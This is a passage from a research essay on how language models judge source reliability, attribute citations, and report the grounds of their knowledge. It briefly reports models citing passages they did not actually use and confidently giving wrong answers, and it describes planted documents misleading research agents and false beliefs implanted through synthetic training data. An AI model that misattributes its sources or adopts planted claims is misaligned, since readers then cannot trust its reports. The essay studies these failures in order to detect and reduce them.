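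Four-fifths of the claims were too high or too low by a factor of two or three, so a knowledgeable model might reasonably ignore many of them whatever the source. That would hide some of the model's sensitivity to source reliability. The contrast with *Whose Facts Win?* still makes sense, because the words "government agency" indicate the type of source, while the name of a news site helps only if the model has learned something about that site's record and uses it.

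### When a weak source repeats itself

The preference for government sources in *Whose Facts Win?* was easy to reverse. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' version in three ways.

| How the prompt presented the social media version | Average change in preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
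| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models shifted almost as much when one user repeated a post, which adds no evidence, as they did for a second user. They hardly responded to a second user when the text appeared only once. This suggests they were reacting more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

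Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers therefore trained Gemma 3, in a version with 4 billion weights, to answer as if the repetition were absent. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, $f_t$, and adjusted a student, $f_s$, to reduce this loss:

$$0.2\,D\big(f_t(\text{once}),\, f_s(\text{once})\big) + 0.8\,D\big(f_t(\text{once}),\, f_s(\text{repeated})\big)$$

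$D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second pulls its answers to repeated text towards the teacher's answers to text that appears once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table by 79.2 percent and kept 72.5 percent of the model's original preference for a government source over no source. It also worked for types of source absent from the training. The researchers don't know whether it would work on messier documents, where two pages may share some facts and differ on others.

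A more capable model can use information about copying if someone supplies it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models would accept false claims about invented people. Two locally run models accepted far more of the claims when given three reports instead of one, and they ignored a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. The researchers wrote the note, so the test doesn't show that Gemini could have discovered the copying on its own.

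### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* (2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test, gave models documents that imitated sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, along with each document's supposed web address. The subjects were fictional, and the prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman set three tasks:

- Answer a question when only an untrustworthy document contains an answer. The model should decline.
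- Answer a question when a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document disagree.
- Write a factual summary of a subject from both kinds of document, leaving out anything that appears only in the untrustworthy one.

The table gives the failure rates when the untrustworthy document was a rambling, conspiratorial text with no known source. In the last two columns, the other document was an encyclopedia article.

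| Model | Answered from the bad source alone | Failed to give the encyclopedia's answer | Used the bad source in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia when the two documents disagreed, yet it used the conspiratorial text in two out of five summaries. With Reddit posts as the weaker source, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 failed on 57 to 87 percent of summaries. So the models could tell the sources apart, but often did so only when the documents contradicted each other. The scoring was strict, since a summary that repeated a fan-fiction claim with a caution might also have counted as a failure.

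While planning one summary, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source. It then drafted a sentence using a claim about grants that appeared only in the fan fiction, and its final summary named the fictional grant programme.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models to rate each site's reliability before updating their answers. The models' ratings correlated moderately well with the published ones (0.41), but the changes in their answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings. Asking for a rating first made models somewhat more responsive to reliability, and it takes almost no extra effort.

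Models can also be swayed by evidence whose flaws they can spot. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), adding a description of methods and statistics to the weakest of several conflicting sources made it the dominant one. Mathematically impossible statistics had nearly the same effect, although models could often identify the flaw when they examined the claim by itself. In logic puzzles, Kawada and Kellis found that models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when it came from an outside source.

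The problem persists in research agents, which search and read many documents before writing a report. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a wrong answer to a collection that also contained the records needed to work out the right one. The accuracy of an agent running on GPT-5.4 fell by 48 percentage points. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents supporting false conclusions for several agents, including Gemini Deep Research. The agents were more likely to adopt a conclusion when its source looked authoritative, but adding more documents after the first made little difference. One convincing page may be enough to mislead an agent, so removing duplicates would not solve the problem.

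### Citations the answer did not rely on

Checking the citations may not be enough to catch such mistakes. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in those summaries had no support in the cited page. A citation can also mislead when the page does support the claim, because a model can answer from its weights and still attach a citation, as Abbas and colleagues showed with the edited pages described earlier.

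Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how a model picks the passage to cite. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights first answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary.

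The model switched its citation to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. The original passage was still in the prompt each time, so the model had no good reason to switch. These figures show how often four matching words can redirect a citation, but they don't directly measure how many of the original citations named a passage the model hadn't used.

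Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None did better than the original model, and one did slightly worse. This is to be expected, because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the model cites.

### Summaries that keep the conclusion and drop the source

A source can also disappear from the prompt after the model has read it. During long tasks or conversations, agents and chatbots often replace earlier text with a short summary because the prompt has limited room. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) studies what happens when the summary contains an error and someone later points it out.

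In one example, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. Kwon led the model to accept that the pens together cost $27, so it arrived at $55. The table shows two notes of limited length that might replace the conversation.

| What the note keeps | What the model can do when told that the pens were added up wrongly |
|---|---|
| "The total is $55" | Nothing useful, because the prices and quantities are gone |
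| "7 notebooks at $4, 9 pens at $2" | Work out the correct total, $46 |

No model, however capable, could recover the right total from the first note, but the models responded differently. Four of the eight models Kwon tested confidently repeated the wrong total, although they declined to answer when they had no note. The OpenAI and Anthropic models usually declined in both cases. But when the software required them to fill in a number, they gave the wrong total 72 to 100 percent of the time with the bad note and never with an empty one.

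Kwon's remedy is to tell the model to keep the data in its notes and leave out any conclusion it can work out again. With this one instruction, a weaker model's notes allowed a correction in 49 to 88 percent of cases, and a leading model's notes always did. Padding the bad note with irrelevant text to the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from what the note contained. The remedy works only when the data is short enough to fit in the note.

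"Source" here means the figures behind an answer, not their publisher, but a summary can lose the publisher in the same way. Suppose an agent reads the register's entry and keeps only "the footbridge opened in 1878". If the council later announces that a clerk swapped digits in some of the register's dates, the agent can't tell whether its note is affected. Keeping "according to the register" would take little space.

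### Keeping facts outside the weights

Ordinary RAG adds documents to a model that already has facts in its weights, so the two can mix in one answer. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a way to keep most facts out of the weights from the start:

1. GPT-4o marks the facts in a sample of text, and a smaller program learns from these examples to mark them throughout the training data. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Tarnbeck footbridge, opened, 1887".
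2. The facts go into a database. In the training text, a request to look up the fact now comes before each value.
3. The training program leaves the values out of the loss, so the model gets no reward for memorising them.

If $D$ is the set of tokens that come from the database, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin D} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model still learns to write the request, since those tokens count towards the loss. When the model answers a question, software looks up the value and inserts it into the text. A developer can then correct or delete a fact by editing the database, without retraining the model.

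This works only if the weights don't hold a second copy of the facts. Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested this in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They deleted facts from thirteen databases, along with every alternative name recorded for each fact, and then asked the model about them. With lookups switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in about 13 of 12,228 tests (0.11 percent).

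With lookups on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7 percent of tests on the original database and up to 13.6 percent on one the researchers had filled with near-duplicates. For example, after the entry for the US capital is deleted, an entry giving Washington, D.C., as the seat of the US government can still reveal the answer. Nearly all the surviving knowledge was therefore in the database, where a developer can find and remove it.

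The audit does not fully establish which facts the weights contain. Even with the full databases, the model gave exactly the right answer only about 33 to 46 percent of the time. It had also learned to answer with lookups, so switching them off may have stopped it from producing some facts that its weights contained.

Moving a fact into a database doesn't preserve its source either. The entry "Tarnbeck footbridge, opened, 1887" is the same whether the program extracted it from the register or the forum. A developer could add a field for each entry's source page and date, but would still need a rule for which year the lookup returns if the register gives 1887 and the forum gives 1878.

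## What a model can report about the grounds of its stored knowledge

A database entry can have a field for its source, but a model's weights have no such field. Someone can still ask the model how confident it is in a date and what the date is based on. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, while the grounds are what it learned the answer from, including who made the claim and on what evidence.

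A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

When a calibrated model gives answers with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent of them are correct. This figure describes the whole set of answers and leaves out a lot about each one.

### Two claims held with the same confidence

Suppose a model assigns 90 percent confidence to two claims, that the Tarnbeck footbridge opened in 1887 and that a nearby tollhouse closed in 1902. It learned the footbridge's date from three copies of a page in the official register, and the tollhouse's date from forty copies of one post on a local-history blog. Suppose also that it assigns the same confidence to 200 dates, half from the register and half from similar blogs.

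| Origin of the dates | Number | Wrong | Correct | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 100 | 2 | 98% | 90% |
| Blogs | 100 | 18 | 82% | 90% |
| All | 200 | 20 | 90% | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on these dates, but its confidence doesn't help a person choose which ones to check. Someone with time to check only 100 would find about 10 of the 20 errors by choosing at random, and 18 by choosing the dates that came from blogs.

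The grounds matter again when someone issues a correction. If the blogger admits that she guessed when the tollhouse closed, that claim loses nearly all its support, but the footbridge's date is unaffected. A reader who has only the same percentage for both claims can't tell which one to withdraw.

Some reports that sound informative would not reveal the difference either.

| What the model might report | Footbridge | Tollhouse |
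|---|---|---|
| Its confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Number of documents that gave the date | 3 | 40 |
| Number of separate investigations behind them | 1 | 1 |
| Where the date came from | Official register | Local-history blog |
| How often such a source gets dates right | 98% | 82% |

The number of documents is misleading because it makes the blog's date look better supported, even though the number of investigations is the same for both dates. The reader needs the source's name and track record, but the track record is useful only if the model has matched the claim to the right source.

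### How often models guess

Late 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the company Artificial Analysis, concern something close to the top row of that table. The benchmark measures how often a model declines to answer when it doesn't have the right answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search.

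The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

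This formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 59 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of the remaining questions.

The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The shares of wrong answers follow from the other two columns. The 65 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its overall score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

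| Model | Month | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | | | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | | | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | | | 59% |

The differences are very large, but a model's hallucination rate depends on its threshold for answering as well as its self-knowledge. If two calibrated models have the same confidence in every answer, but one answers when it is at least 30 percent sure and the other only when it is at least 90 percent sure, the first will have a much higher hallucination rate. The overall score adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right adds $2p - 1$ points on average. Answering therefore raises the expected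 score when $p$ is above 50 percent and lowers it when $p$ is below 50 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra may be unable to detect when it is likely to be wrong, or it may detect this and answer anyway. Jackson and colleagues note that most benchmarks reward guessing, which could have encouraged it to answer when unsure.

The test doesn't cover sources. Jackson and colleagues took their questions from authoritative publications but wrote them so that the answers wouldn't depend on knowing a particular publication. For example, their question-writing program discarded a question about when someone last modified the documentation for Python 3.13. Law is an exception, because the wording of a statute is part of the subject. A model that learned an answer from forty copies of a blog post gets the same mark as one that learned it from an official manual. Even a model with a hallucination rate of zero might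 be unable to name the source of anything it got right.

### Confidence that collapses under pressure

A model can also abandon one answer more easily than another that looks equally certain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading text to the prompt, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 percent. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until a group of other AI agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

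The researchers suspected that an answer would hold up better if the model also knew related facts. For each question they wrote about eight others on the same subject and calculated

$$S = \hat p_{\text{target}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of attempts the model gets right, and $m$ is the number of related questions. If a model is always right about Viana's post but right only half the time on each related question, $S$ is 0.5. Xu and colleagues then looked only at questions the model had always answered correctly without pressure. When other agents argued for a wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35 percent of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35 percent with the lowest. Three other models showed a similar gap.

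Asking related questions therefore provides information that the model's confidence does not, and it works without access to the weights. But it measures how much the model has stored about the subject, and a model can store a great deal about a hoax. If the blogger had written forty posts about the tollhouse and its invented toll-keepers, the tollhouse's date could easily score higher than the one line in the register.

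### A trace of when a model learned something

A model's internal activity might contain information about a source that its answers never mention. *Fresh in memory*, described earlier, found related information about the order in which a model had learned things. After the model had trained on six groups of people under aliases, one group at a time, a probe could tell the first group from the last. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity for each group, the six averages fell almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

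A group's position on the line depended on more than when the model was first trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on an early group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line, and 15 passes through a group moved it further along than 5 did. Balancing the examples for thirteen simple statistics, including measures of the model's confidence, made little difference to the probe at most positions in the text, so the trace contains information that a report of confidence would leave out.

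A smaller experiment in the same paper gave the least encouraging result for recovering sources. The model was trained in two stages that covered the same people but used different questions, such as someone's birth date in one stage and their occupation in the other. The probe had to identify which stage contained a particular question. It was right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the signal disappeared after further training on all the data mixed together. The model had kept a durable trace of when it was trained on a person, but only a faint one of when it was trained on a particular claim about them. A source has to be matched to a claim, because different facts about the same subject can come from different places. If the register gives the footbridge's opening date and a blog names its designer, a trace attached to the footbridge as a whole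 would not show which source gave which fact.

Timing also reveals the source only if the developer trained on one source at a time. Ordinary training mixes the register's pages with pages from other sources.

### Whether implanted falsehoods look different inside the model

*Believe It or Not*, which implanted false claims using thousands of synthetic documents, also tested whether those claims leave a distinctive trace. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activity of a 70-billion-weight Llama model as it processed ordinary true and false statements, then applied the probe to 24 implanted claims. For most, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the fact it replaced as false. The main exceptions were blatant errors, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

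This probe can't establish that a belief is deeply held. It gave similar results when the researchers merely asserted the claims in a prompt, even though the model soon dropped those claims when challenged.

A stricter test used a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same way, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each claim. Since half of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

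It identified most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, including all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. Readers would most need a warning about these claims, because they couldn't detect them by common sense.

What the probe detected is less clear. Slocum and colleagues found that it relied partly on internal features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal something seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have been picking up how the documents were written. Slocum and colleagues caution that a claim can look different inside a model without the model disbelieving it. A trace of the documents' style would give a little information about where a claim came from, but it would not record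 who made the claim.

### Why a trace may never reach the answer

A probe is separate from the model. In its simplest form, it calculates

$$P(\text{register}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers that one layer produces and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ using examples for which they already know the right label. Nothing requires the rest of the model to use the same pattern. If someone shifts the activity by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction $w$, the log probability of a given report changes by approximately

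$$\delta\; w \cdot \nabla_h \log p(\text{report})$$

This product is zero if the later layers don't use that direction. Suppose the activity is two numbers, and the second is 1 for claims from the register and 0 for claims from the blog. If the later layers use only the first number, a probe that reads the second can identify the source every time, but the model's answers about the source will be no better than chance.

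Training can teach the later layers to use a trace. In *Fresh in memory*, a model trained to report when it had learned some aliases could usually do the same for others. *Fresh in memory* does not claim that models use the trace in ordinary answers, and it leaves open whether a model could report when it had learned an alias without this training. To train a model to report its sources, a developer could take the correct labels from stored web addresses.

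Models can fail to recall even the facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text in the article, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which went in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. The standard is strict, because missing one of the four questions counts as a failure, but the gap is still large.

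The reverse questions resemble naming a source. A model may know that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band played its first concert there. But when models could choose the answer from a list, they did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. If a publisher's name came before a claim in training, a model might therefore recognise the publisher in a list without being able to produce the name. Reasoning also helped models recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

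A direct request for honesty seems to do less. When Slocum and colleagues told their 70-billion-parameter model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed, its acceptance of the implanted claims fell only slightly. The probe that could pick out most of the falsehoods came from the smaller model, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the idea that a trace can exist without affecting what the model reports.

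### Recalling a source and reconstructing one

If someone asks where a date came from, a model can recall the source or reconstruct a likely one. It recalls the source if its report depends on which document contained the claim in training. It reconstructs the source if it works out who would probably publish such a claim. For example, it might cite an official register for a bridge's opening date because such registers often list those dates. According to the research on source monitoring described at the start, people also rely heavily on reconstruction.

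Reconstruction can be useful. If the register supplied 80 of 100 dates and a blog supplied the other 20, a model that always names the register will name the right source 80 percent of the time, even with no record of where any date came from. But it will name the wrong source for all 20 of the blog's dates, which most need checking. A reader who believes the model's attribution will be 98 percent sure of dates that are right only 82 percent of the time.

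Step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to tell which of these a model is doing. It may help the model recall the source, as it did with the Wikipedia facts, but it also gives the model more opportunity to build a convincing guess.

A model's detailed, consistent explanation of how it knows something may accurately reflect its training data and still provide no support for the claim. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, when another model argued against the implanted claims, the trained model often argued back with supporting details from the fictional account behind the synthetic documents. It had learned this invented evidence in training, along with the claims themselves.

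### A test that would separate them

Random assignment could settle whether a model recalls its sources. An experiment might work like this:

1. Invent 2,000 bridges, each with an opening year and a designer, and four publications with meaningless names.
2. Assign every claim to one publication at random, so that the two claims about a bridge often come from different publications. Use the same sentence patterns for all four and shuffle the documents, so that neither style nor timing reveals the source.
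3. Give the publications different track records. On a separate set of claims, let other documents confirm two of the publications 95 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent of the time.
4. Train the model, without any practice in naming sources. Then ask it for a bridge's opening year, how sure it is, which of the four publications gave the year, and how often that publication is right.
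5. Start again with the original model, reassign the claims and track records, and repeat the training.

As with the earlier proposal to move a date between two registers, the reassignment will change the model's reports only if it recalls its sources. With four publications, guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. If the model either recalls the source or guesses at random, the share it recalls is

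$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

An accuracy of 40 percent would then mean the model recalled the source of 20 percent of the claims. A second version could give the model practice in naming the sources for half the bridges. If it then did much better on the other half, it would already have had the information and lacked only the ability to report it.

The model might be more confident in years from the reliable publications but name the publications at random. Its confidence would then reflect source reliability, but a reader couldn't check the reason for it. Or the model might name the right publication but be equally confident in years from all four. A reader who knew the publications' track records could then judge how far to trust each year.

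Several experiments described earlier cover parts of this design. In one, random strings served as source tags with good or bad track records. Models learned less from the sources with bad records, but the researchers used a probe to look for a memory of the tag instead of asking the model. Models trained to cite could name random document numbers, but only after practice, and the experiments did not vary how reliable the documents were. *Fresh in memory* asked the model directly, but this was also after practice, and the questions were about timing rather than authorship.

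None of these experiments shows whether a model without practice can name the source of a claim, or whether a model that names the source correctly can also report that source's track record. They also used models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Larger models may well retain more about their sources, but they could still be unable to report it. Calderon and colleagues found that increasing a model's size raises the number of facts it stores without necessarily making it better at recalling them.
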